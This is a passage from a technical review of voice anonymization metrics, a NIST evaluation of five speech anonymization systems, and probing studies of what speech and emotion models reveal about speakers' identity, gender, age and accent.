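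Šterns, Drossos and colleagues (2026), in *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure*, measure how much evidence one trial utterance gives an attacker who compares it with a fixed list of people. They convert the similarity scores into a probability for each person on the list. In leading systems from the 2024 challenge, some with EERs of about 48%, the worst utterances disclosed as much as 1 bit. One bit doubles the attacker's chance of a correct guess, for example from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20.

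### Searching a crowd

*Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization* (Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) defines linkability as the probability that the right person gets the highest score among N enrolled people. Random guessing would give 1/N. The idea comes from European guidance on when data count as anonymous, and the French data protection authority validated the framework.

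A 2024 VoicePrivacy baseline was tested on Common Voice, with one utterance per test speaker, against an attacker who had retrained on the baseline's output. Linkability was 77% with 20 enrolled people and 21% with 10,000, while 1 − EER stayed at roughly 80% to 90%. Linkability falls because each additional person is another possible false match, even though no single pair becomes harder to judge. Even so, 21% is about 2,100 times the chance level for 10,000 people.

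An older measure, also called linkability, compares the score distributions of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. *Evaluating X-vector-based Speaker Anonymization under White-box Assessment* (2021) reports it alongside the EER, with values of 0.90 for women and 0.96 for men on original speech. These values measure how separate the two distributions are, not the probability of identifying one speaker among many.

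The cumulative match rate, CMC@k, is the share of searches in which the right person appears among the k best matches. It is useful when an investigator can check a shortlist by hand. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) reports it for five systems tested on 223 speakers. With the leakiest system, VOXLET, the right person came first in 12.3% of searches and was in the top 50 in 45.1%. With shuffled speaker labels, the figures were 0.48% and 21.5%.

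Two other systems had top-50 rates of about 11%, well below the shuffled baseline. The searches ranked clips rather than people, and clips of the same person tend to lie close together, so the 50 nearest clips probably came from only a few people. Shuffling the labels breaks up these clusters and makes a hit more likely, so the low rates do not mean that these systems protected people better than chance would.

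*Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (2025) converts such rankings into bits, using a measure called similarity rank disclosure. If the right person comes first with probability p among N people, a first place discloses log₂(Np) bits. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues applied the measure to systems from the 2024 challenge, with 40 speakers, in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*. Two of the systems had almost the same EER, 40.9% and 40.8%, but the right speaker came first 4.6% of the time with one (0.88 bits) and 69.4% of the time with the other (4.79 bits).

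The team behind the second system had anonymized speaker by speaker, which is the mistake described earlier that weakens the official attacker. Chandra and colleagues also suspect that the system left the enrollment voices effectively unaltered, so they no longer matched the trial voices. Their own test avoided this mismatch because it pooled all the recordings before dividing them up.

### Who is worst protected

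A low average score can mean that everyone is fairly safe, or that most people are safe and a few are exposed. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) calculated linkability separately for each of 4,949 speakers. The study combined two anonymization systems, three attackers and three amounts of speech into 18 set-ups, and ran 55 searches per speaker in each. Many speakers had scores near 0 and many others near 1, with few in between.

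The exposed speakers mostly differed from one set-up to the next. Dufour and colleagues called a speaker easy to link if their score was in roughly the top quarter for that set-up. Only five speakers were easy to link in all 18 set-ups, but 86.9% were in at least one. When only the attacker changed, the lists of easy speakers had an average overlap of 0.39, measured as shared names divided by all names on either list. When only the anonymization system changed, the overlap was about 0.29. Two unrelated lists, each with a quarter of the speakers, would overlap by about 0.14, so the voice itself matters to some extent, but one test isn't enough to draw up a reliable list of the people at risk.

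### Attributes instead of identity

A speaker's sex, age group or accent alone does not usually identify them, but a combination may. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) profiles 72 celebrities by gender, three age groups, 29 accents and six professions. A speaker's k is the number of people in the set with the same profile, including the speaker, so a speaker with k = 1 is unique. If an attacker knows the profiles and picks at random among the people who match, the expected success rate is the number of distinct profiles divided by the number of people. For example, if eight people fall into four profiles, shared by 1, 1, 2 and 4 people, the rate is 4/8, or 50%.

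With the true attributes, 38.9% of the speakers were unique. With attributes that classifiers inferred from many unaltered recordings of each person, 31.9% were unique, although the classifiers got profession right only 60% of the time. These mistakes did not reliably protect people, and the share with k below 5 rose from 65.3% to 68.1%.

Consistent mistakes can help the attacker. Rahman and colleagues inferred a profile from one unaltered utterance and looked for the same profile in a reference list. The attack failed 72% of the time when the list held true attributes but only 67% when it held inferred ones. If a classifier always mistakes a Canadian speaker for an American, both inferred profiles contain the same error and still match. For speech altered by four VoicePrivacy baselines, the attack on inferred profiles failed 71% to 82% of the time, while guessing among 72 people would fail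 98.6% of the time.

The Soft Biometric Leakage Score (SBLS) measures how well a system hides such attributes. Seo, Aulov and Phillips (2025), in *Measuring Soft Biometric Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, define it as

SBLS = 0.4 P_attr + 0.4 P_assoc + 0.2 P_subgroup.

Despite the name, a higher score means less leakage, and each part runs from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights by judgment.

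P_attr is based on how well an existing classifier ranks speakers by an attribute, as measured by the AUC. For gender, for example, the AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5. Leakage for each attribute is the amount by which the AUC exceeds 0.5, divided by 0.5, and P_attr is 1 minus the average leakage.

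P_assoc is 1 minus the average mutual information between the true labels and the classifier's guesses, where mutual information is expressed as a fraction of its maximum. It detects patterns that accuracy misses. If a system made every man sound like a woman and every woman like a man, the guesses would all be wrong, but an attacker could reverse them to recover the true labels.

P_subgroup covers groups such as young men or older women. If L_g is the leakage for group g, then

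P_subgroup = 0.7 (1 − max L_g) + 0.3 × min(1 − L_g) / max(1 − L_g).

The first term depends on the worst-protected group and the second on how unequal the protection is. This part of the score is the hardest to interpret because an AUC compares members of a class with non-members, and it is unclear how to calculate one for sex within a group that contains only men.

### Alignment between embedding spaces

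Anonymization might move every speaker vector but keep the overall arrangement, so that an attacker could undo the change with one transformation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) tests for this by looking for weighted sums of the original vectors that correlate strongly with weighted sums of the altered ones. Procrustes analysis is stricter because it allows only a rotation or reflection of the whole set. It then measures how closely each altered vector points in the direction of its original.

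Systems can rank differently on alignment and match rate. In Seo and colleagues' 2025 study of identity leakage, VOXLET had the highest match rates but an average CCA correlation of only 0.627. Another system, RASP, had a correlation of 0.854 but ranked the right speaker first in only 3.0% of searches. A search succeeds if an altered vector is closer to the right person's vectors than to anyone else's, which can happen even when the overall arrangement of vectors has changed a lot.

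### The NIST evaluation of September 2026

In *Beyond EER*, Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied most of these measures to each of five systems from a US intelligence research program on anonymizing live speech. They used more than 22,000 segments per system and over 3.4 million trials. The four test sets came from three collections of recorded speech. All the speakers spoke English, and their native language was English, Spanish or Hindi.

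VOXLET adds noise to a speech model's vectors and rebuilds the audio. RASP separates the content from the speaker and substitutes a new speaker vector. SHADOW generates new audio codes and converts them to an artificial voice. PHORTRESS represents speech as mouth movements and resynthesizes it with a fabricated identity. The baseline replaces each short stretch of speech with similar stretches from other voices.

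Four speaker recognizers served as attackers: TitaNet, ECAPA-TDNN, Hyperion and OLIVE. The EERs below are for pairs of one original and one altered recording, averaged over all four recognizers and all test sets. The match rates and CCA correlations are averages over TitaNet and ECAPA-TDNN.

| System | EER | Right speaker first | SBLS (sex and age) | CCA | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
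| PHORTRESS | 49.8% | 1.5% | 0.920 | 0.70 | 70% |
| SHADOW | 45.4% | 3.1% | 0.593 | 0.87 | 37% |
| Baseline | 39.6% | 4.9% | 0.877 | 0.91 | not reported |
| RASP | 38.9% | 8.1% | 0.617 | 0.89 | 44% |
| VOXLET | 27.8% | 24.9% | 0.728 | 0.91 | 24% |

PHORTRESS did best on every privacy measure in the table, and it was the only system whose CCA correlation was below 0.734, the value the researchers got from randomly paired recordings. However, speech recognizers made about seven errors for every ten words of its output. VOXLET preserved the words best but was the least effective at hiding the speaker.

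SHADOW is second at hiding identity and last at hiding attributes. The classifier had an AUC of 0.955 for sex and 0.541 for age, so the leakages are 0.91 and 0.08, and P_attr is about 0.505. With a P_assoc of 0.776 and a P_subgroup of 0.403, SHADOW has a low SBLS score of 0.4 × 0.505 + 0.4 × 0.776 + 0.2 × 0.403 = 0.593. Unaltered speech scored 0.456.

A voice can reveal the speaker's sex almost perfectly and still be hard to trace to one person. Sex supplies at most 1 bit of information, while picking out one person among the 223 in the largest test set takes about 7.8 bits (log₂ 223). The baseline, by contrast, hid sex well, with an AUC of 0.569, but left more of the information that distinguishes individuals.

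The choice of weights has little effect on this result. Under seven different weightings, the top three systems on the SBLS stayed the same, and only RASP and SHADOW sometimes changed places. Adding accent as a third attribute lowered VOXLET's score the most, from 0.728 to 0.674, because the classifier could still recognize accents fairly well in VOXLET's output.

NIST also ran four other kinds of trial. In two of them, the same-speaker pairs still contain one original and one altered recording, but the different-speaker pairs contain either two originals or two altered recordings. The other two are consistency trials, which test whether a person's altered voice stays recognizably the same, and distinctness trials, which test whether different artificial voices can be told apart. The ideal EER for both of these is 0%.

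| System | Mixed, two originals | Mixed, two altered | Consistency | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHORTRESS | 64.1% | 86.8% | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| SHADOW | 55.5% | 80.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Baseline | 55.4% | 60.9% | 4.9% | 30.9% |
| RASP | 48.8% | 88.6% | 20.0% | 27.6% |
| VOXLET | 36.5% | 66.8% | 5.9% | 50.0% |

When both recordings in each different-speaker pair were altered, every EER was above 60%. Seo and colleagues explain that anonymization makes different people's voices more alike, so the recognizers give these pairs high scores. If the decisions for RASP were reversed, the attacker would be right 88.6% of the time, but mostly at detecting whether both recordings had been through the software. These EERs indicate that the voices have become alike, but they don't measure how well each person is hidden.

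Even the ordinary EERs need careful interpretation, because NIST did not retrain the recognizers on the altered voices. PHORTRESS's 49.8% therefore doesn't show how well it would protect against a semi-informed attacker. Some of the recognizers also performed poorly on one set of low-bandwidth recordings before any anonymization. TitaNet's EER on the originals was 29.7% at 8 kHz, compared with 4.75% for the same speakers at 16 kHz. RASP's EER on this set rose from 26.3% at 16 kHz to 45.3% at 8 kHz, but part of that apparent gain in privacy may come from the recognizers' poor performance on 8 kHz audio.

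### One classifier as the attacker

The SBLS figures depend on a single attacker, a set of attribute classifiers called VoxProfile. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a more varied set of attackers would give a more complete assessment. The problem is clearest for age. VoxProfile could barely detect age even in the original recordings, where its AUC was 0.66, so its low AUC on altered speech, between 0.48 and 0.56, cannot show that a system hides age.

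The classifiers had also not been adapted to the altered speech, and an attacker who trains on it may do much better. Tsaprazlis and colleagues first tried to detect gender and accent in anonymized speech by measuring how similar attribute vectors were, and the results were close to random. A simple classifier trained on vectors from the same kind of model classified both attributes almost perfectly. But they had chosen the replacement voices by gender and accent, so the classifier may partly have detected the attributes of the new voice instead of those of the original speaker.

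SBLS results have also changed between studies. In 2025, Seo, Aulov and Phillips tested systems with the same five names as those in the 2026 study. They also used VoxProfile, on a set with the same 223 speakers and 2,983 segments as one of the 2026 test sets. In 2026, PHORTRESS, VOXLET and the baseline scored within 0.01 of their earlier results, but SHADOW fell from 0.874 to 0.542 and RASP from 0.849 to 0.634. SHADOW and RASP had probably changed, since the other three scores hardly moved, but the 2026 study does not discuss the difference.

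## What speech models carry about identity, emotion and demographics

Unlike the systems in the NIST evaluation, most speech models are not designed to hide the speaker, and probes can recover a good deal about a person from the models' vectors. How much they recover depends on the attribute, the layer and the model's training task, as well as on the recordings and the probe.

Four encoders appear in most of the studies. Three of them, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, are self-supervised, which means they learn from audio without transcripts by predicting hidden stretches of it. *InsideSSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) compares their training tasks. wav2vec 2.0 has to pick the correct sound unit for a hidden stretch from a set of candidates. HuBERT predicts which cluster of similar sounds the hidden stretch belongs to, and WavLM does the same from audio with added noise or a second person's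 speech. The fourth encoder, Whisper, learned from recordings paired with transcripts. None of these tasks uses labels for the speaker's identity, gender, age or emotion.

### Identity

Zhou and colleagues also ran their Whisper test on the other three encoders, using the same 20 Mandarin speakers from the AISHELL-1 corpus. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy after they compressed the best layer's vectors to eight numbers per recording.

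| Encoder | Best layer | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy at last layer | Accuracy from eight numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 1 of 12 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 85.3% |
| HuBERT | 5 of 12 | 99.5% | 95.3% | 69.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1 of 12 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 82.2% |
| Whisper (base) | 3 of 6 | 97.5% | 92.0% | 74.5% |

A test with only 20 speakers is so easy that it hides most of the difference between layers. On AISHELL-3, which has 98 speakers, WavLM's accuracy was about 97% in layers 0 to 4 but only about 76% in layers 9 to 12. Guessing would give 1%. After compression to 32 numbers, layer 0 still gave 95.8% and layer 12 gave 62.7%. So identity is harder to read from the later layers, but accuracy there is still well above chance.

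These are all closed-set results, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating them as verification results for new speakers. Accuracy also falls when a person's way of speaking changes. In a separate test with 91 actors, the team trained a speaker classifier on every emotion but one and tested it on the one left out. It identified the speaker correctly 89.2% of the time on average, but only 75.4% of the time when the emotion left out was anger. A classifier trained on 100 people's read speech identified the same people's singing only 23.7% of the time.

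Identity tends to peak early because much of it is in the sound itself. Zhou and colleagues separated recordings into pitch and spectral envelope (the broad pattern of strong and weak frequencies that the vocal tract's shape produces), then combined one speaker's pitch with another's envelope. As measured by one speaker recognizer, speech that kept only a person's envelope retained 79.3% of its similarity to that person's voice, while speech that kept only the pitch retained 26.2%.

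The first layers of an encoder still closely reflect this kind of acoustic detail. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) compared measured voice properties with the main directions of variation at each layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. For most properties, the correlation peaked in layers 1 to 10 and then dropped.

Later layers do more of the computation that the training task requires. A model can predict a hidden sound more easily if it represents an "ee" in much the same way for every speaker. Phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, are usually easiest to read from the middle layers. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) tracked how this arrangement developed. The acoustic pattern in the low layers formed within a few thousand training updates, but the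 phoneme peak appeared only late in a run of 650,000.

A speech model can make phonemes easier to decode while keeping information about the speaker. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) found that in wav2vec 2.0 models trained on different languages, the directions for speakers and phonemes were largely orthogonal, so one layer can hold both. Speaker accuracy peaked in the early layers and sometimes also in the final one, probably because the self-supervised task pushes the last layers back toward features that resemble the input.

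Whisper fits this account less well. Layer 3 of Whisper-base sounds early but is halfway through the encoder. Stuhlmann and Saxer (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper*, measured how strongly each layer's vectors correlated with speaker labels for 50 people speaking five languages. The correlation was highest in layers 1 to 5 for wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R, its multilingual relative. For Whisper it peaked at layer 13 of 24, again about halfway. (They call this the large Whisper encoder, which normally has 32 layers, so they may have used the medium one.)

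Stuhlmann and Saxer suggest that the input may explain the difference. Whisper starts from a spectrogram, while wav2vec 2.0 passes raw audio through seven convolutional layers before its first numbered layer. Layer 1 therefore comes after a different amount of processing in each model.

### Identity in discrete tokens

Many systems convert speech vectors into discrete tokens, which take less space and suit language models. The simplest method, k-means clustering, sorts the vectors into k clusters and replaces each vector with its cluster's number. *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that this can remove information about the speaker.

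Zhou and colleagues found that the amount of speaker information removed depends mainly on the number of clusters. They gave a classifier only the counts of each HuBERT token in a recording, without their order, and had it identify which of the 20 AISHELL-1 speakers was talking.

| HuBERT layer | 50 clusters | 200 clusters | 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 43.0% | 75.3% | 96.2% |
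| 12 | 40.7% | 68.3% | 84.2% |

With 50 clusters, most tokens probably distinguish speech sounds. With 1,000, the same sound in different voices can get different tokens, so the token counts can help identify the speaker.

Tokens from EnCodec, a neural audio codec, gave lower scores. EnCodec describes each moment of sound with a series of codes, each capturing some of what the previous ones missed. The first code alone gave 53.5%, the third 67.2% and the eighth 36.7%, and no combination exceeded 68.8%. The codec rebuilds a recognizable voice from its tokens, so they must contain the information, but simple counts miss much of it. The lower scores therefore don't mean that EnCodec tokens are more private than HuBERT tokens.

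### Gender and accent in Whisper

In the encoder of Whisper-large-v3, gender becomes easier to read in deeper layers. Glazer and colleagues trained a gender probe and tested it on 500 clips. Its accuracy was 55.5% at layer 0, close to guessing, and peaked at 94.6% at layer 25 of 32. The information was already present at layer 0, but a linear probe could not read it from time-averaged vectors.

Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, also probed Whisper-large-v3 for gender and found almost the same best accuracy, 95.9%. But their accuracy peaked 41% of the way through the encoder, around layer 13. Since both teams used the same model, the difference must come from the recordings and the probes.

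Glazer and colleagues averaged the vectors over time before training the probe. Roll and colleagues trained probes on the vectors for individual moments in seven English corpora and averaged the position of the peak across the corpora. For corpora that did not identify speakers, they split clips into training and test sets at random, so the same person could appear in both and a probe could label a test clip correctly by recognizing the speaker. They acknowledge that this may inflate accuracy in the early layers.

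The position of a peak is also unreliable. With 500 test clips and accuracy near 95%, chance alone typically moves a score by about one percentage point either way. If several layers score about equally well, which one scores highest may be partly luck.

The two studies of accent agree more closely on the layer than on the accuracy. Roll and colleagues used probes to identify a speaker's first language from six options, including Hindi and Korean. Accuracy for Whisper-large-v3 peaked at 58.2%, compared with about 17% for guessing, at 71% of the model's depth (around layer 23). Glazer and colleagues tested New Zealand, Welsh, South African and Indian accents, where guessing would give 25%, and report 97.0% accuracy at layer 22. However, their appendix gives only 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25, the highest figure it lists. The appendix figures may come from a different set of test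 clips, since they all fit 50 clips per accent, while the main text describes 337 clips in total. Accent is clearly readable in either case, but the 97% figure needs confirmation.

A system can also lose such information after the encoder. Fucci and colleagues probed two translation systems on both sides of the adapter, the component that converts speech vectors into a form the translation model can use. In ZeroSwot, the probe's macro-F1 for gender fell from 89.6% before the adapter to 61.4% after it. In SeamlessM4T, it fell from 68.5% to 54.0%, close to guessing. The probe could pick out the most informative moments in a recording, so averaging over time doesn't explain the low scores.

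### Age and other groups

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, examined a wider range of attributes in wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. They used two collections of short commands to smart speakers. The larger has 170,000 utterances from 1,038 people, labeled for gender, five age groups and eight dialects. The other is labeled for ethnicity, economic background and whether the person is a native speaker.

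The researchers' first linear probes did much better on the training speakers than on new ones because they had learned which individuals belonged to which group. To prevent this, the researchers made each probe compress the model's vector to five numbers before predicting the group. They also trained a second classifier to identify the speaker from the same five numbers, and adjusted the compression to make that classifier fail. The five numbers should then describe the group more than the individual.

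These probes predicted most attributes better than chance, but only gender with near-perfect accuracy. Some models gave a weak signal for ethnicity and others none, and no model gave a consistent signal for economic background. Probes identified individual speakers almost perfectly, even among more than 1,000. Identification was easier because those probes were trained and tested on speech from the same people, while the probes for group attributes were tested on speakers who were not in their training data.

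Children's ages are easier to predict than adults', probably because children's voices change so much as they grow. *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* (2025) tested versions of wav2vec 2.0 on PFSTAR, a corpus of children's speech. The best accuracy was 84.25% for age, with 11 classes, and 94.57% for gender. The models clearly outperformed standard acoustic features for age. For gender, only the larger models did so by a statistically significant margin, because the acoustic features already worked well.

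Sinha, Kathania and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Age and Gender*, extended this work to HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec. They found the strongest cues to children's age and gender in the early and middle layers. The pattern held when they tested on different speakers and a different corpus.

### Emotion from other models, and gender from emotion models

*Is Text All You Need?* (2026) tested whether a speaker's emotion can be predicted from Whisper's vectors. A linear probe on the time-averaged vectors was 57.6% accurate on speakers who were not in its training data, compared with 23.7% for always choosing the most common emotion.

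*EmoNet-Voice* (2025) is more negative, describing unmodified Whisper encoders as unable to capture emotion. Its developers trained the encoder further on emotional speech before using it to recognize emotion. The two findings are compatible if they are judged by different standards. A probe that is wrong on four recordings in ten would make a poor product, but it still shows that a transcription model's vectors carry information about how the speaker feels.

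Models trained to recognize emotion also reveal the speaker's gender. Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2019), in *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition*, trained models to predict either activation (how calm or excited a person is) or valence (how negative or positive the feeling is). They assumed an attacker who has the encoder and other recordings of speakers whose gender is known. The attacker runs these recordings through the encoder, trains a small neural network to predict gender from the resulting vectors, and then applies that network to the target's vectors.

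The table gives the average of the attacker's accuracy on women and on men, across two to four datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

| Input to the emotion model | Model trained on activation | Model trained on valence |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 65–70% | 56–61% |
| Transcript | 61–62% | 55–59% |
| Both | 69–70% | 62–68% |

The speech models leaked gender even though the researchers had first rescaled the acoustic features separately for each speaker, which removes differences in average level between voices. The attacker would probably have done better without that step. When the researchers retrained the emotion models to hide gender, the attacker's accuracy fell to between 52% and 59%.

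*Privacy Risks in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Alsenani, Guha and Vinciarelli, 2023) reports a much wider range of gender classification accuracy, from 51% to 95%, for a single emotion recognizer. The attacker intercepted values from an early layer and fed them into a gender classifier. Accuracy was 95% when that classifier had the same architecture and training data as the emotion model, 82% when only the architecture matched, and 51% to 53% for some classifiers with very different architectures. A random classifier would have scored 49%.

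The low scores are weak evidence of privacy. The attackers seem to have trained their classifiers on ordinary speech features rather than on the emotion model's vectors. If so, a classifier with a different architecture would have received inputs in a form it wasn't trained on. Someone with a copy of the emotion model could avoid this by training on its vectors, as Jaiswal and Mower Provost's attacker did.

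### Words and recording conditions in speaker vectors

Models trained to recognize speakers also retain information unrelated to identity. Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Information Encoded in X-Vectors*, studied a network trained only to tell 5,994 speakers apart. An ideal speaker vector would be the same whatever the person said and whatever microphone they used. The researchers computed the network's speaker vectors, called x-vectors, for recordings of 62 other people and trained small neural networks on them to predict facts unrelated to identity.

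The vectors contained a good deal of information about the words. For ten phrases that many speakers had recorded, the F-score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.48 with vectors of 128 numbers and 0.81 with 768. Predictions of whether the researchers had slowed down or sped up a recording were nearly 100% accurate among three speeds. For most recordings, the predicted length was within half a second of the true one.

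Raj and colleagues tested whether speech vectors carry information about the channel, such as the microphone and the room, by using them to predict which of more than 800 recording sessions a clip came from. The largest vectors gave about 45% accuracy, compared with roughly 0.1% for guessing. Most errors were between two sessions of the same speaker.

The evaluation probably made some of these tasks too easy. The researchers made extra copies of each recording with added noise, music or background speech, then split all the copies at random between training and test sets. A test clip could therefore have a near-duplicate in the training data, and a probe might have matched the recording instead of extracting its words or channel from the vector. Even so, speaker vectors clearly contain more than the speaker's identity, so sharing them can reveal something about what a person said.

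### Weight changes in federated training

An attacker without a recording's vectors may still be able to learn about the speaker from a model's weights. In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of a shared model on the user's own data and sends only the changed weights to a server. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, tested what the server could learn about a user from those weights after the device had trained on a single utterance.

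The attacker has the shared model and public recordings with known attributes. It trains one copy of the model on each recording and summarizes every block of weights by its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. For the small version of Whisper, this reduces 244 million weights to 1,916 numbers. The attacker then averages the summaries for each group, such as native speakers, and assigns the target to the group with the closest average.

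| Attribute | Speakers in the dataset | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 200 | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Age 18–24 or 35–44 | 70 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 200 | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria or none | 15 | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 24 | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 24 | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 24 | 46% | 48% | 73% |

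Guessing would give about 50% in each row. Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by problems with controlling the muscles used for speaking.

Gender is among the easiest attributes to read from vectors but was the hardest to infer from weight changes. Al-Ali and colleagues suggest this is because the shared models had already learned from many men and women. An unfamiliar kind of voice causes larger errors, and correcting those errors changes the weights more distinctively.

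The researchers tested this explanation with accents. The attack on wav2vec 2.0 first identified ten accents with at least 90% accuracy. The researchers then trained the shared model on 137 recordings of other people with those accents and repeated the attack. Accuracy fell to 20% or less for all ten. Five accents that were not in the extra training remained easy to identify, with precision between 81% and 100%.

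The near-perfect results for age are harder to accept. Herron and colleagues predicted age much less accurately from the models' vectors, even though that should be easier than predicting it from a summary of weight changes. Their task was harder in one way, because they used more age groups. But the recordings of the 35 younger and 35 older men may also have differed in something other than age, such as the equipment used. The tests for emotion and dysarthria used so few speakers that many of the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT results could be due to chance.

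### Sound-event embeddings

Smart speakers and wearables often listen for sounds such as alarms, coughs or breaking glass. Some send an encoder's vectors to a server instead of the audio, which may seem more private. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2027) used two-second speech clips from Common Voice to test four encoders used for this purpose. An attacker with one labeled clip per person trained a linear classifier to recognize the speaker in other clips.

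| Encoder | Speaker (guessing: 20%) | Gender (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 72% | 100% |
| PANNs | 52% | 83% |
| AST | 51% | 88% |
| YAMNet | 43% | 73% |

The study has only 100 clips from five speakers, three men and two women. The same people appear in the training and test sets for gender, so a probe could memorize the gender of each of the five voices. The results show that vectors from sound detectors can reveal who is speaking, but the results are too limited to estimate how often an attack would succeed in a real home. The difference between PANNs and AST on speaker identity is too small to rank the two models.

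### Comparing layers and training tasks

The most informative comparisons change a model's training and keep the rest of the test the same. Herron and colleagues started from the same pretrained encoders and trained some further to transcribe speech and others to identify speakers. Training for transcription made gender and age much harder to detect in the later layers, while training for speaker identification kept them detectable there. Neither kind of training much changed how easily dialect, ethnicity and native-speaker status could be detected.

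Herron and colleagues suggest that this reflects what each task needs. Age and gender mainly affect the sound of the voice, which helps identify a speaker but matters less for recognizing words. Dialect changes how people pronounce words, so a speech recognizer has to account for it to transcribe them correctly.

The targets of self-supervised training also have an effect, though a smaller one. *SPEAR* (2025) compared two versions of an encoder with the same architecture and training data. One learned to predict which of 2,000 clusters a sound belonged to, and the other a more detailed set of codes. The detailed codes raised speaker identification from 86.6% to 88.4% and emotion recognition from 67.6% to 68.3%.

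Separating the effects of training and architecture is much harder when models differ in both. Roll and colleagues compared 17 Transformers with 7 Conformers, which add convolutions to each layer to detect short patterns in the sound. On average, information about gender and accent peaked earlier in the Conformers, which they attribute mainly to architecture. But 12 of the 17 Transformers are versions of Whisper, and averaging the published figures separately for Whisper and the other Transformers gives a different result.

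| Encoders | Number | Average depth of gender peak | Average depth of accent peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformers | 7 | 16% | 35% |
| Whisper | 12 | 34% | 67% |
| Other Transformers | 5 | 15% | 34% |

The other Transformers peak at almost the same depth as the Conformers, so for these two attributes the difference comes from Whisper. Training on transcripts cannot by itself explain the difference, because several of the Conformers were also trained on transcripts. Whisper's mix of tasks, its training data and its spectrogram input are all possible causes, and we cannot separate their effects by comparing these models.

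Results from different studies are even harder to combine. A 95% score for identifying one of 20 known speakers and a 95% score for identifying a stranger's gender reflect different amounts of information. A probe may also rely on something correlated with the attribute, as Bourrel and colleagues point out. An accent probe, for example, might partly detect differences in recording quality between groups. The studies therefore provide better support for ranking the layers of one model on one test than for ranking models or attributes in general by how much they leak.

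These limits matter for privacy decisions. Alsenani and colleagues found that gender became harder to recover from deeper layers of their emotion recognizer, and they suggest running more of a model on the user's device before sending anything to a server. In Whisper-large-v3, a linear probe does far better at layer 25 than at layer 0, but sending the layer 0 vectors would not be safer. Whisper's weights are public, so an attacker who intercepts those vectors can run the remaining layers and apply the probe at layer 25.

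## Why the information is learned and why it resists removal

Training doesn't reward a speech recognizer for representing a speaker's gender or identity, but probes can usually recover both from its vectors. Song and Shmatikov, who call this overlearning, found the same thing in models of faces, photographs, text and medical records. They also tried to remove the extra information through training, with limited success.

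### The attack and what it recovered

Their attacker intercepts a representation z* from a model split between a device and a server, but never sees the input that produced it. The attacker can run the encoder E on other inputs and has an auxiliary set of examples (x, s) with known attributes, which need not come from the same source as the unseen input. As in Jaiswal and Mower Provost's attack on emotion models, the attacker trains a model on the auxiliary examples to predict s from E(x), then applies it to z*.

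Song and Shmatikov attacked the last layer before the output, where unrelated information should be least useful to the model. In the table, "guessing" means always choosing the most common answer.

| Dataset | The model's task | Attribute | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Whether a patient's mortality index is above zero | Age, in nine ranges | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| UTKFace | Gender of a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
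| FaceScrub | Gender of a face | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Places365 | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Twitter | Author's age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Yelp | Review score | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| PIPA | Identity of a face | Whether two faces come from one photo | 68.5% | 88.0% |

Such an attack would be unsurprising if the task label revealed the attribute. To rule this out, Song and Shmatikov report Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, and all their values are below 0.15. The values for FaceScrub and Places365, 0.044 and 0.052, cannot be right. V should be 1 for both, because a person's identity determines the gender label and the type of scene determines whether it is indoors. The published values are about what the formula gives if one divides by the larger number of classes instead of the smaller. The finding still holds, because knowing someone's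 gender only about doubles the chance of identifying them correctly, and the attack did more than 20 times better than guessing.

Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and ran the race attack on images of White, Black, Asian and Indian people. The attack was right 61.95% of the time on the classifier trained on White faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian, almost as often as on the ordinary classifier (62.18%). Differences between races could not have helped these classifiers in training, since each training set contained only one race. The attacker learned the racial categories from the auxiliary images, and the categories were easy enough to separate in the classifiers' vectors.

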